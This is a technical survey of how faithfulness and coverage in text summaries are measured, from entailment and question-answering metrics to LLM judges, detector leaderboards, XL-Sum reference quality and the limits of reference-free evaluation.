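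Splitting the article into sentences can separate facts that a summary statement combines. For example, "The centre that the council approved on Tuesday could create 100 jobs" follows from the visitor centre article, but no single sentence in it supports the whole statement. A compromise is to compare each statement with a short passage. *SAUCE* (Sung, Kandula and colleagues, 2026) does this for summaries of phone conversations, using five-line passages.

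An entailment model was tested on statements that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a conversation. Given only the relevant passage, the model accepted 88% of the supported statements and rejected 64% of the unsupported ones. When it searched the whole conversation for the best match, it accepted 92% but rejected only 40%, because each extra passage adds a chance of a false match and taking the highest score keeps any that occurs. Raising the acceptance threshold from 0.9 to 0.98 lowered acceptance of supported statements to 85% and raised rejection of unsupported ones to 61%.

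Many of the false matches involved the wrong tense or the wrong person. For example, the model classified a speaker's remark that "he plays on Murphy Brown" as support for the claim that the speaker was in the show. But the method requires little enough computation to run on large collections, because models of this kind have under half a billion parameters.

### Question answering

Question-answering metrics rely on the idea that a faithful summary and its source give the same answers to the same questions. *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021) describes three steps in two early examples, QAGS and FEQA:

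1. One model picks out names and key phrases in the summary and writes a question that each of them answers.
2. Another model answers the questions from the source.
3. The metric compares the two sets of answers.

In the earlier example of a bridge closure, the first model might generate the question "How long will the bridge be closed?" The summary's answer is six weeks and the article's is eight, so the metric detects the error and shows where it is.

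Questions drawn from the summary can only test whether the source supports it. To test coverage, a metric has to draw questions from the source and check whether the summary answers them. *QuestEval* (2021) uses both kinds, computing precision from the summary's questions and recall from the source's, then combining them in an F-score as ROUGE does. According to *QFS-Composer* (2026), QuestEval also weights each source question by importance, so failing to answer a minor one lowers the score only slightly. A model assigns these weights.

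*QAFactEval* (2021) compared ways of carrying out each step, proposed better components and suggested combining the result with an entailment score. *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (2022) explains that QAFactEval's question-answering part corresponds only to QuestEval's precision, so it doesn't measure coverage.

Question-answering metrics use a lot of compute for their accuracy because they need one model to write questions and another to answer them. Malin and colleagues add that either model can fail. A vague question tests nothing, and a wrong answer makes a faithful summary look unfaithful. The method works best when the answer is a phrase in the text, so it is less suitable for summaries that combine ideas in new words.

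### Checking one claim at a time

A summary is often right about most things and wrong about one. Claim-based methods split it into short statements that can each be true or false, check each statement against the source, and report the share that it supports. Here is an invented article and summary:

- **Source:** "Harbridge library reopened on Monday after a nine-month refurbishment costing £400,000. The council paid for most of the work, and a local charity gave £50,000 for a new children's room. From January the library will open for 40 hours a week instead of 50 because it is short of staff."
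- **Summary:** "Harbridge library has reopened after a nine-month refurbishment paid for by a local charity, but it will cut its opening hours in January to save money."

| Claim in the summary | Does the source support it? |
|---|---|
| Harbridge library has reopened. | Yes |
| The refurbishment took nine months. | Yes |
| A local charity paid for the refurbishment. | No, the council paid for most of it |
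| The library will cut its opening hours in January. | Yes |
| The purpose of the cut is to save money. | No, the reason is a shortage of staff |

The source supports three of the five claims, so the summary scores 0.6. If we had treated the first two claims as one, the score would have been 2/4, or 0.5, even though the summary and its errors are the same. Scores are comparable only if we use the same method to split each summary into claims.

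Splitting claims into smaller ones before checking them also costs money. *MiniCheck* (2024) put the cost of checking about 13,000 claims with GPT-4 at $107, or $212 if GPT-4 split them first. The paper also found that splitting wasn't needed on its test data. A small model trained for the task did almost as well as GPT-4 and was more than 400 times cheaper.

The benefit of checking a summary in parts seems to depend on the summary's length. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) describe a commercial checker that breaks each claim into parts and asks several models about them. They examined 15 CNN/DailyMail summaries that the full system judged correctly but one of its models misjudged when given the whole summary. In eight of them, the difference came from checking one sentence at a time. The full system was too strict on XSum, whose one-sentence summaries paraphrase heavily. It accepted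 65% of the supported summaries, while the single model accepted 77%.

### Coverage depends on a list of what matters

Claim-based methods can also measure coverage by checking whether the summary supports facts drawn from the source. SAUCE uses GPT-4o to list the 20 most important facts in a conversation, then computes the share that the summary supports. Because the list varies between runs, SAUCE generates it five times and combines the results, keeping duplicates so that facts listed repeatedly count more.

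Suppose a model lists three important facts about the library: it has reopened, it will cut its hours, and the reason is a staff shortage. The summary contains two of them, so its coverage is 0.67. If the list also includes the cost of the work and the council's contribution, coverage falls to 0.4. All five facts come from the article, but it doesn't show which list is better. Library users might prefer the short list, and local taxpayers the long one. Sung and colleagues acknowledge that importance is subjective and suggest telling the model which topics to prefer.

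They also showed why support and coverage need separate scores. When GPT-4o summarised transcripts full of speech recognition and translation errors, it wrote vaguer summaries. Coverage fell by nearly half, but a support score alone would have missed most of the loss in quality, because at least 90% of the summaries' claims still followed from the correct transcript.

The evidence that SAUCE's scores match people's rankings is limited. Twelve participants ranked summaries written by four language models, which gave 132 pairs to compare. Kendall's correlation was 0.48 between SAUCE's coverage score and the participants' rankings for informativeness, but only 0.26 between its faithfulness score and their rankings for accuracy. Without ties, a correlation of 0.26 means that the score and the participants put about 63% of pairs in the same order. The participants agreed with each other on only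 60%, so the test couldn't have shown much closer agreement.

### LLM judges that read the source

An LLM judge can replace all these steps with a single prompt that contains the article, the summary and scoring instructions. One early prompt had ChatGPT rate consistency from 0 to 100. *LLM-ReSum* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a prompt that requires scores from 1 to 5 for clarity, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, each explained in a sentence or two. An LLM judge can measure support or coverage, depending on the instructions, but if the prompt requests "coverage of the important information", the model has to decide what is important.

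Nguyen and colleagues compared 14 automatic metrics with judges based on three fairly small open models, without using references. In the table, the judges' score is the one that most of the three models gave. The figures are Kendall correlations with human ratings:

| Metric | SummEval, accuracy | SummEval, coverage | XSum, accuracy | Scientific papers, accuracy | Government reports, coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
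| ROUGE-L | 0.55 | 0.32 | −0.02 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| BERTScore | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.52 | −0.46 |
| SummaC (trained version) | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| QuestEval | 0.57 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.27 | −0.36 |
| Three LLM judges | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.00 |

The XSum column is the hardest test of support because all its summaries come from one model, so a metric has to tell that model's good summaries from its bad ones. ROUGE-L and BERTScore had no relation to the human ratings there, the entailment metric had a moderate one, and the judges did best. The other columns appear to compare whole systems, which is easier.

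The judges did worse on the long documents. Nguyen and colleagues report that these average about 27,000 words, but they also report an average of 105 words for XSum summaries, which are single sentences. They probably counted characters, in which case the documents average closer to 4,500 words. The judges' poor results would then be more surprising, though each of these datasets has only 17 documents and 12 systems. For accuracy on the government reports, the largest of the three judges still reached 0.66 on its own, compared with 0.52 for the best older metrics. The paper also reports perfect correlations on patents, but these are weak evidence because they are based on six systems at most.

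Nguyen and colleagues then had a model rewrite summaries using a judge's comments. People preferred the new version for coverage in 97% of cases, for accuracy in 62% and for clarity in 46%. The comments apparently helped more in finding missing content than in finding errors, although a rewrite can also improve coverage just by being longer.

An LLM judge can make errors that simpler metrics can't, because it has learned facts that aren't in the article. To study this, Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of 1,336 news summaries in *Evaluating LLMs' Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization*. They inserted short descriptions of people or places into correct summaries. For example, one summary mentions a hospital in Belfast. Adding "a city of the United Kingdom" makes a true statement that the article doesn't support, and adding "a city in America"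 makes a false one. The judge had to classify each summary as having no hallucination, a true one or a false one.

GPT-4o's F1, averaged over the three categories, was 0.46, compared with 0.32 for random guessing. Asking it to reason step by step hardly helped. In 19 of the 30 errors the team examined, GPT-4o labeled the summary free of hallucinations because it relied on its own knowledge or assumed the added detail came from the article. The best method split the summary into claims and looked for evidence in the article before consulting outside knowledge. It corrected 11 of those 19 errors but raised the overall F1 only to 0.50.

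This task is harder than deciding whether an article supports a summary, because the judge also has to decide whether unsupported details are true. The insertions are artificial and GPT-4o is now an old model. But BBC openings tend to add true background details, so a judge that overlooks such details will overrate summaries written in that style. LLM judges also have other biases, such as favouring their own writing.

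Examples can make judges more accurate. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, tested 12 language models and one specialised checker on material from 14 benchmarks, and found that frontier models given a few examples in the prompt were among the best. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), from the AI company Vectara, introduced FaithJudge, a judge that is first shown other models' summaries of the same article, in which people have marked the hallucinations. According to the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), it agrees with human labels much more closely than either a judge without examples or a specially trained detector does. But people have to annotate summaries of every article first, so the method suits a fixed benchmark better than new material.

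Frontier judges are also more expensive than trained checkers, though the gap varies. *InFi-Check* (2026) estimates that its checker costs a third to a sixth as much as the best closed models. On long documents with long claims, the checker takes about 34 to 38 seconds per case, while a frontier model takes around 50.

### How accurate are the best detectors?

The main public test is LLM-AggreFact, which combines 11 datasets of claims that people have labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. Its test set has 29,320 claims, including whole summaries of CNN/DailyMail and XSum articles. These were the leading scores in mid-November 2026, in balanced accuracy:

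| System | Average of 11 datasets | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 79.5 | 76.5 | 75.0 |
| nimble-v4-max | 79.5 | 67.6 | 78.6 |
| Clef | 79.0 | 67.3 | 75.7 |
| Decider v1.2 | 78.7 | 65.5 | 77.9 |
| Jev 1.13.0 | 78.7 | 67.2 | 75.5 |

The four systems below GauntletScore are *decision models*, which give probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. The differences between the averages are too small to matter, since the 95% interval for GauntletScore runs from 78.5 to 80.5. A general frontier model did about as well, scoring 79.6 on a sample of 2,992 claims where GauntletScore scored 80.0. The large lead on CNN/DailyMail is less certain than it looks because only 57 of those 558 summaries are unsupported, of which GauntletScore caught 33.

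Some of the remaining error comes from the labels. Seo and colleagues found that about 16% of the examples in their collection were ambiguous or wrongly labelled, enough to change the ranking of models considerably. *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) looked at the checkers' own errors on LLM-AggreFact and found that the most common were caused by shared words (5.3% of all examples), followed by failures to combine evidence from different parts of the document (4.6%).

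Researchers often use a detector to estimate what share of a system's summaries are unfaithful, and an accuracy near 80% leaves a lot of room for error. Hobbs and Hinson give enough detail to compare the true share of unsupported summaries with the share that a detector would report:

| Summaries | Unsupported according to people | According to GauntletScore | According to one of its decision models alone |
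|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | 10% | 10% | 6% |
| XSum | 49% | 60% | 49% |

Each detector correctly estimates the rate of unsupported summaries on only one of the two datasets. Even the correct rates are partly luck, because wrongly rejected summaries offset missed errors. On XSum, the single model wrongly rejected 67 summaries and missed 68 unsupported ones. A detector can therefore give the right rate for one kind of summary and be off by ten percentage points for another.

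The same uncertainty affects rankings of language models by how often they hallucinate. Vectara has each model summarise the same unpublished articles and scores the summaries from 0 to 1 with its own detector, counting any score below 0.5 as a hallucination. Hobbs and Hinson report that the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had hallucination rates between 6.5% and 19.2% on 22 October 2026. The rate for GPT-4.1, from April 2025, was 5.6%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 12.1%, compared with 7.0% for the much older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

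*The FACTS Leaderboard*, a set of benchmarks from Google, shows a similar pattern among models from 2025. In its test of whether answers stay within a supplied document, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2%, ahead of GPT-5 at 69.6% and the newer Gemini 3 Pro at 69.0%. Two benchmarks with different tasks suggest that newer models aren't reliably more faithful to a document. Vectara's figures are weaker evidence of how large the differences are, because its detector may misjudge newer models' writing more often.

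## How do rankings on XL-Sum change when the article is the standard?

GPT-3.5-Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, ranked first of seven systems when researchers scored their XL-Sum summaries by word overlap with the references, but last when they scored the same summaries by word overlap with the articles. The length of its summaries explains most of this reversal. The researchers got a more reliable result by checking claims against the articles, which showed that the references were less faithful than the summaries of any of the seven systems.

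### Seven systems scored both ways

*Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries*, by Gilhuly and Shahzad, tests summarisation systems on 6,370 English XL-Sum articles of 100 to 400 words. TextRank, the oldest system, is an algorithm that copies the two sentences it ranks as most important. T5-small and BART-large are small language models with extra training in summarisation. Mistral-7B, Llama3-8B, Falcon-40B and GPT-3.5-Turbo are general language models that were prompted to write at most two sentences, though Falcon-40B often exceeded this limit.

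The researchers computed ROUGE and BERTScore first against the reference and then against the article. They also used GPT-3.5-Turbo to judge each summary's consistency with the article in two ways, claim by claim and through questions and answers. They ran the article-based tests on the references too, treating them like system summaries.

| | Average words | ROUGE-1, reference | ROUGE-1, article | BERTScore, reference | BERTScore, article | Consistency, claims | Consistency, questions |
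|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextRank | 51.5 | 0.133 | 0.347 | 0.800 | 0.885 | 0.879 | 0.798 |
| T5-small | 45.2 | 0.214 | 0.299 | 0.805 | 0.904 | 0.876 | 0.816 |
| BART-large | 51.0 | 0.216 | 0.351 | 0.813 | 0.914 | 0.876 | 0.831 |
| Mistral-7B | 52.5 | 0.255 | 0.322 | 0.840 | 0.913 | 0.872 | 0.807 |
| Llama3-8B | 61.5 | 0.250 | 0.331 | 0.849 | 0.912 | 0.874 | 0.804 |
| Falcon-40B | 66.0 | 0.242 | 0.365 | 0.850 | 0.910 | 0.854 | 0.788 |
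| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 39.0 | 0.267 | 0.242 | 0.822 | 0.885 | 0.899 | 0.806 |
| XL-Sum references | 20.6 | – | 0.107 | – | 0.846 | 0.686 | 0.620 |

When the article is the standard, the ranking of models on XL-Sum depends on the metric. Falcon-40B has the highest ROUGE-1 score against the article but the lowest consistency on both checks. GPT-3.5-Turbo has the lowest ROUGE-1 score but the highest consistency on the claim-based check.

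Some of the figures require caution. GPT-3.5-Turbo's averages leave out 388 articles, about 6% of the total, because a content filter rejected them, mostly for describing violent crime. TextRank scores 0.133 on both ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L against the references. For the two scores to match, nearly all the words it shares with the references would have to appear in the same order, so one of the numbers is probably a copying error.

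The BERTScore results also conflict with the paper's description of them. According to the text, GPT-3.5-Turbo scores high against the references, but in the table it is fourth of seven, well behind the other three general language models. The text also says that scores between 0.800 and 0.850 indicate that all the summaries are very similar in content to the references. Scores in that range don't show this, since even two random sentences can score about 0.83.

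### Length explains most of the reversal

An article has many more words than its summary, which limits the ROUGE score that the summary can get against it. If the summary has $m$ words and the article has $n$, at most $m$ words can match, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{matches}}{m+n} \le \frac{2m}{m+n}$$

For a 250-word article, the highest possible ROUGE-1 score against the article is 0.15 for a 20.6-word reference, 0.27 for a 39-word GPT-3.5-Turbo summary and 0.42 for a 66-word Falcon-40B summary. On articles of that length, GPT-3.5-Turbo would have come last even if it had copied every word of its summaries from the article, because the next lowest system, T5-small, scored 0.299. Across the seven systems, average summary length correlates with ROUGE-1 against the article at 0.81.

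Short summaries have an advantage when they are scored against the references. On average, at most 20.6 words can match a reference, so the highest possible F1 score is 0.69 for a 39-word summary and 0.48 for a 66-word one. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the shortest summaries of the seven models, which helped it in the ranking based on references but hurt it in the ranking based on the article.

Dividing each score by its limit gives recall against the reference and precision against the article. BART-large and TextRank score slightly above the limit for 250-word articles, so the table assumes 240-word articles. The figures are rough because they come from averages.

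| | Share of the reference's words in the summary | Share of the summary's words in the article |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-40B | 51% | 85% |
| Llama3-8B | 50% | 81% |
| Mistral-7B | 45% | 90% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 39% | 87% |
| BART-large | 38% | 100% |
| T5-small | 34% | 94% |
| TextRank | 23% | 98% |
| XL-Sum references | – | 68% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo now ranks fourth when scored against the references and fifth when scored against the articles. The middle column isn't a fair ranking either, since a longer summary has more chances to include a word from the reference. But it puts the systems in the same order as BERTScore, which suggests the BERTScore table is right and the paper's description of it is wrong.

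The last column mainly measures copying. TextRank copies whole sentences, and BART-large and T5-small evidently take nearly all their words from the article. The same three systems lead on ROUGE-L against the article, which also rewards keeping the words in order. The 68% for the references is consistent with Hasan and colleagues' finding that 32% of the words in XL-Sum's English summaries don't occur in the article.

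How much a summary copies from its article is a poor guide to its quality. *SEAHORSE* (2023), a Google DeepMind collection of human ratings for 96,645 summaries in six languages, also tests ROUGE-L against the article. The ROUGE-L scores had a correlation of 0.13 with ratings of whether the article supports the whole summary, and 0.03 with ratings of whether the summary captures the main ideas. One rated summary of advice on how to avoid crying at a funeral reads: "Make your face feel emotional. Relax your face. Relax your face." Its first sentence has no basis in the article, but the summary scored higher on ROUGE-L than about 80% of the others. A correct one-sentence summary about a UN official who backed Apple in a dispute with the FBI scored near the bottom 10%.

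### Are the differences larger than the judge's errors?

The consistency scores don't depend on length in this way, but they do depend on the judge. Gilhuly and Shahzad tested the judge by having it check each summary against itself. The right answer is always yes unless a summary contradicts itself, so a perfect judge would have a *self-check score* of 1. They call this score the meta-evaluation score.

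On the claim-based check, the judge wrongly rejected 7% to 13.5% of the facts in each of the seven systems' summaries, with the lowest rate for GPT-3.5-Turbo and the highest for T5-small. The systems' consistency scores differ by at most 0.045, less than the smallest error rate, and the researchers accept that differences this small may not be enough to rank the systems. The references score 0.168 below Falcon-40B, the lowest-scoring system, a gap larger than the highest error rate.

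The question-based check is less conclusive. The references again score 0.168 below Falcon-40B, but this gap is barely larger than the highest of the judge's error rates, which range from 13% to 17%.

An error rate that was the same for every system would lower all the scores without changing the order. The judge's error rate varies, however, and it is lower for the general language models than for the systems that copy. A simple model shows how much this matters. Let $p$ be the true share of supported claims, $a$ the share of supported claims that the judge accepts, and $b$ the share of unsupported claims that it accepts by mistake. The consistency score is then

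$$c = pa + (1-p)b, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{c-b}{a-b}$$

The self-check score is an estimate of $a$. If the judge never accepts an unsupported claim, $b$ is 0 and the corrected score is simply $c/a$:

| | Self-check, claims | Corrected consistency, claims | Self-check, questions | Corrected consistency, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextRank | 0.888 | 0.99 | 0.835 | 0.96 |
| T5-small | 0.865 | 1.01 | 0.833 | 0.98 |
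| BART-large | 0.867 | 1.01 | 0.834 | 1.00 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.906 | 0.96 | 0.859 | 0.94 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.921 | 0.95 | 0.872 | 0.92 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.910 | 0.94 | 0.861 | 0.92 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.931 | 0.97 | 0.858 | 0.94 |
| XL-Sum references | 0.939 | 0.73 | 0.845 | 0.73 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo falls from first to fourth on the claim-based check. Its lead was doubtful anyway, because it was judging its own summaries and LLM judges tend to favour their own writing. The three systems that copy most are now at the top, which makes sense because an article nearly always supports a sentence copied from it. TextRank should score close to 1 for this reason, so its uncorrected 0.879 is a good indication of the judge's error. The two checks originally ranked the systems quite differently, but they almost agree after the correction.

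Both corrected scores for the references are 0.73, and the true figure may be lower. If the judge accepts 30% of unsupported claims, the claim-based estimate falls to 0.60. The self-check can't detect this error because it contains no unsupported claims, so a judge that always answered "true" would get a perfect score. The correction also assumes that the judge is as accurate with a whole article as with a two-sentence summary, when it is probably less accurate.

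Two results count against the possibility that the judge is unreliable on journalists' writing. The references have the highest self-check score of all on the claim-based check, and professionally written summaries from another dataset scored 0.856 for consistency, within the range of the seven systems. Those summaries cover different articles, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the problem lies with XL-Sum's references and not with human writing in general.

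The estimate is also consistent with the human audits of XL-Sum, which counted summaries instead of claims. If each claim has an independent 27% chance of being unsupported, a reference with two claims has a 47% chance of containing at least one unsupported claim, and a reference with three has a 61% chance. One audit found unsupported content in 37% of the English references, and another found it in about 70%.

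Gilhuly and Shahzad conclude that there is no value in using ROUGE or BERTScore to score systems against these references. Their results support this for faithfulness, but the two researchers didn't measure relevance. One article they used is about plans for a Robin Hood attraction in Sherwood Forest, including a visitor centre. TextRank summarised it with two quotations from local officials, neither of which mentions the visitor centre. A summary like that can be entirely faithful and still tell readers very little. The reference-based metrics ranked TextRank last, while the claim-based check ranked it second.

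### Choosing a model by ROUGE or by entailment

Developers also use metrics to decide what data to train on and when to stop training, so a choice of standard can affect the summaries themselves. Aharoni and colleagues tested this on all 45 language versions of XL-Sum. They trained three versions of mT5-XXL, a multilingual model with about 14 billion parameters:

- a plain version, trained on every article-summary pair
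- a filtered version, trained only on the pairs where their entailment model classed the summary as supported
- a labelled version, trained on every pair, with a marker in front of each article to show whether the summary was supported.

When the labelled version wrote new summaries, the input always began with the marker for "supported".

The team saved copies of each version, called *checkpoints*, during training. They then picked the checkpoint with the highest ROUGE-L on a development set and the one with the highest entailment score. The mFACE raters judged the resulting summaries for support and overall quality, as they did the references.

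| Version and metric used to pick the checkpoint | Training steps | ROUGE-L | Entailment | Fully supported, according to raters | Good summary, according to raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, ROUGE | 15,000 | 33.65 | 64.3 | 44% | 37% |
| Plain, entailment | 3,600 | 33.18 | 67.8 | 47% | 40% |
| Filtered, ROUGE | 12,000 | 34.00 | 72.2 | 46% | 39% |
| Filtered, entailment | 2,200 | 32.98 | 76.5 | 52% | 45% |
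| Labelled, ROUGE | 8,800 | 33.02 | 72.2 | 49% | 41% |
| Labelled, entailment | 3,400 | 33.28 | 71.4 | 47% | 40% |
| XL-Sum references | – | – | – | 31% | 27% |

The checkpoint with the lowest ROUGE-L score got the best human ratings for both support and overall quality. Choosing the filtered model by ROUGE would gain one ROUGE point but lose six percentage points on each human measure. Across the six checkpoints, human support ratings correlate at −0.75 with ROUGE-L and 0.86 with entailment. With only six checkpoints, whose ROUGE scores span just one point, the negative correlation may not hold elsewhere. It is safer to conclude that ROUGE hardly distinguished between models that the raters scored differently.

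Much longer training also raised ROUGE scores. For the plain model, 11,400 extra steps added half a ROUGE point, but the share of fully supported summaries fell by three percentage points. A likely reason is that the model first learns to summarise and then to imitate BBC openings more closely, including the way they often add details that aren't in the article. The team didn't test this explanation.

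The benefit of filtering is less clear than it looks in the table. Aharoni and colleagues attribute the gap in entailment between the plain and filtered models mainly to the poor quality of the unfiltered data. But they also trained a model on randomly chosen pairs, using as many as in the filtered set. With all the checkpoints chosen by ROUGE, the entailment scores were 64.4 for the plain model, 69.6 for the random one and 72.2 for the filtered one. About two thirds of the improvement therefore appeared without any selection for faithfulness. Perhaps a model trained on fewer pairs imitates the references less closely. Each model was trained only once, and the raters didn't judge the one trained on random pairs.

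The entailment scores have another weakness, because the same entailment model selected the training data and graded the results. When ROUGE was used to choose both models, the filtered model scored eight points higher than the plain one on entailment, but only two points higher on the raters' measure of support. The human ratings are the better evidence, and they favor the filtered model chosen by entailment over all the others by a statistically significant margin.

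Length doesn't explain that model's lead, even though shorter summaries have less room for mistakes. Its summaries were 87% as long as the references. The labelled model chosen by entailment produced even shorter summaries, at 81%, but raters found fewer of them fully supported.

The same ratings show how well each metric works on individual summaries. ROUGE-L against the reference correlated at 0.15 with support and 0.12 with overall quality, while the entailment model reached 0.36 and 0.33. Scoring ROUGE-L against the article instead didn't help. *SEAHORSE* reports correlations of 0.09 with both support and overall quality on the mFACE ratings. Changing the standard therefore helps little if the metric still only counts matching words.

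Metrics trained on human ratings did better than either. Aharoni and colleagues trained separate models to predict their raters' judgements. On held-out summaries, the predictions had a correlation of 0.57 with the ratings for support and 0.53 with those for overall quality. A similar metric trained on SEAHORSE's ratings had a correlation of 0.52 with the mFACE ratings for support across all 45 language versions, although its training data covered only six languages.

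### What raters found without looking at the references

SEAHORSE's ratings also allow a direct comparison between the references and newer, larger models, because raters judged both through the same process. Without seeing the article, they first judged whether a summary was comprehensible, free of repetition and grammatical. They then read the article and judged whether it supported everything in the summary, whether the summary captured the main ideas, and whether it was concise. They never compared a system's summary with the reference.

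Pooled over four datasets, raters found 54% of the references fully supported. For PaLM, a Google model from 2022 with 540 billion parameters, the figure was 69% after training on each dataset's references. About 38,000 of the rated summaries are for XL-Sum articles, and the results for these alone are more varied. Each cell gives the percentage of summaries that raters found fully supported and then the percentage that captured the main ideas:

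| Language | References | mT5-XXL, trained on references | PaLM, trained on references | PaLM, one example in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 60 / 74 | 62 / 73 | 62 / 59 | 73 / 68 |
| Spanish | 31 / 49 | 39 / 43 | 50 / 66 | 76 / 70 |
| Russian | 48 / 82 | 44 / 76 | 68 / 83 | 78 / 66 |
| Turkish | 46 / 82 | 54 / 78 | 62 / 83 | 77 / 72 |
| Vietnamese | 37 / 65 | 38 / 67 | 52 / 67 | 69 / 43 |

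In English, the trained PaLM model beats the references on support by only two percentage points, which could easily be chance. In the other four languages, it beats them by 15 to 20 points.

PaLM, given a single example, was the most faithful system in every language, ahead of the references by 13 points in English and 45 in Spanish. The references captured the main ideas more often than PaLM in every language except Spanish. XL-Sum's references are therefore a poor standard for faithfulness but, outside Spanish, a reasonable one for choosing what to include. In the dataset's original audit, the Spanish references were also the weakest at conveying the main point.

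When PaLM was trained on the references, the share of its summaries that were fully supported was 10 to 26 percentage points lower in all five languages than when it was given one example. The share that captured the main ideas was 11 to 24 points higher in Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese, but lower in English and Spanish. The model apparently learned from both the journalists' choice of content and their unsupported details.

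Copying accounts for part of the difference. Across all four datasets, 14% of the summaries by PaLM with one example began with the opening words of the article, compared with about 1% for the trained version. The article supports any text copied from it, though its opening words may not contain the main point. But 14% is too small to explain a 26-point gap in Spanish, unless copying was much more common there or took other forms.

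Some rankings stay the same when summaries are judged against the article. The smallest mT5 model, with 300 million parameters, did worse than the references on both measures in all five languages. In English, raters found that 40% of its summaries were fully supported by the article and 44% captured the main ideas. When a system is this weak, the reference is usually the better summary, so moving closer to it is likely to improve the system's output. The two standards produce different rankings once systems are more faithful than the references.

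The percentages depend on the raters. SEAHORSE reports 60% for the English references, which is close to the 63% from XL-Sum's own annotators but twice the 30% from the mFACE raters, even though SEAHORSE and mFACE used the same definition of support. Pairs of SEAHORSE raters who judged the same English summary agreed on support 69% of the time and on main ideas 61% of the time. Comparisons between references and systems within one study are more reliable than the percentages themselves, because the same pool of raters judged both.

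### What carries over to newer models

The newest of these systems is Llama 3, from 2024, so comparisons such as Llama 3 against Falcon-40B no longer help anyone choose a summariser. The findings about the references will stay relevant for longer, because the references haven't changed and three groups of researchers found them less faithful than the output of competent models.

Poor reference summaries are likely to affect newer models through prompts and leaderboards. *Unraveling the Capabilities of Language Models in News Summarization* (2025) tested 20 models on three news datasets, using automatic metrics, human ratings and LLM judges. Adding example summaries to the prompt didn't improve the results and sometimes made them worse, which the paper attributes to the poor quality of the datasets' reference summaries.

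Researchers still rank XL-Sum systems by ROUGE. In 2026, Rafi and colleagues reported a best English result 1.5 ROUGE-1 points above an earlier model's. In the mFACE comparison, the model that raters liked less scored one ROUGE-L point higher, so a gain like Rafi and colleagues' doesn't establish that the summaries are better.

The frontier models that Liu and colleagues tested in 2026 were less faithful than human writers. This finding gives little support for using XL-Sum's human references, because XL-Sum was not among the five datasets tested and its references had already scored below GPT-3.5-Turbo for faithfulness.

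## What can go wrong when no reference is used?

Scoring XL-Sum summaries against the articles keeps the faults of the references out of the results. It also saves the labour of writing and verifying references, as *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2025) points out. But many source-based scores rise when a system copies more or writes longer summaries, an LLM judge's choice between two summaries often changes when their order is swapped, and the article alone isn't enough to assess every aspect of a summary.

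*On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) makes the most general objection, that researchers shouldn't use reference-free metrics to measure progress at all. This objection would apply even to a metric that correlates highly with human ratings. Other critics focus on accuracy. For example, *Not All Metrics Are Guilty* (2023) says that reference-free metrics correlate less with human ratings than reference-based metrics do.

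### Why a source-based metric is also a summariser

To write a summary, a language model scores possible summaries of the article and searches for one with a high score. If $x$ is the article and $y$ is a possible summary, the model supplies a function $\theta(x,y)$, and its output is roughly the $y$ that makes this function largest. A source-based metric $M(x,y)$ is a function of the same two texts, so it can do the same job:

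$$g_M(x) = \arg\max_{y} M(x,y)$$

Here $g_M(x)$ is the highest-scoring summary, which the metric would produce if it were used as a summarizer. Anyone can search for this summary, because the search requires only the article. Systems whose summaries resemble $g_M(x)$ are also likely to score well. A better summary is likely to lose points for being different, even if a person wrote it. A system can't run the same search on a reference-based metric, because the score also depends on a reference that the system doesn't have when it writes.

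By definition, no output can score higher than the one a metric rates best. Experiments are needed to show whether a practical search can come close to that output, and whether metrics rank systems similar to themselves above human writers. Deutsch and colleagues tested Prism-src and COMET-QE, which score translations, and QuestEval, which scores summaries using questions about them.

The searches were simple. For QuestEval, a program built each summary by repeatedly adding whichever article sentence raised the score most. For COMET-QE, it picked the highest-scoring translation from a translation system's list of candidates. The best German-to-English entry in a 2019 translation contest scored 0.347 on COMET-QE, while this reranking scored 0.478. For every language pair and both summarisation datasets in the study, the search beat all existing systems on the metric it was optimising. Its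 outputs were often average or worse on reference-based metrics. On one of the summarisation datasets, the summaries that maximised QuestEval had some of the lowest ROUGE-2 scores.

The metrics also ranked human text low. QuestEval scored nearly all the systems above the reference summaries, and Prism-src scored all but one of the German-to-English systems above the human translations. One German sentence says that a man isn't ill but has a bad hangover (*Kater*, which also means "tomcat"). Prism-src gave the correct human translation −1.6 and gave a better score, −0.4, to a machine translation in which the man "has only one powerful cat".

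To test whether the metrics favour similar systems, the team treated each metric's best output as a reference and measured how closely the other systems' outputs matched it. On average, this similarity had a correlation of 0.95 with the Prism-src scores, 0.92 with COMET-QE and 0.88 with QuestEval. Using these metrics is therefore much like using a machine-written reference. The QuestEval result is the least certain because it depends on the similarity measure. When BERTScore measured similarity, QuestEval's average correlation was 0.74, and it fell to 0.49 when the machine-written reference came from reranking instead of sentence selection.

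### Does the argument survive poor references?

Deutsch and colleagues assume that the human texts are very likely better than the machine ones. This is reasonable for professional translations but doubtful for their summaries, where the human texts are the highlights from CNN/DailyMail.

Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, asked people to read CNN/DailyMail articles and rate from 1 to 5 how well each summary covered the important information. The references averaged 2.94, while the four systems averaged between 3.24 and 3.76. When QuestEval ranks systems above the references, its ranking may simply match human judgments.

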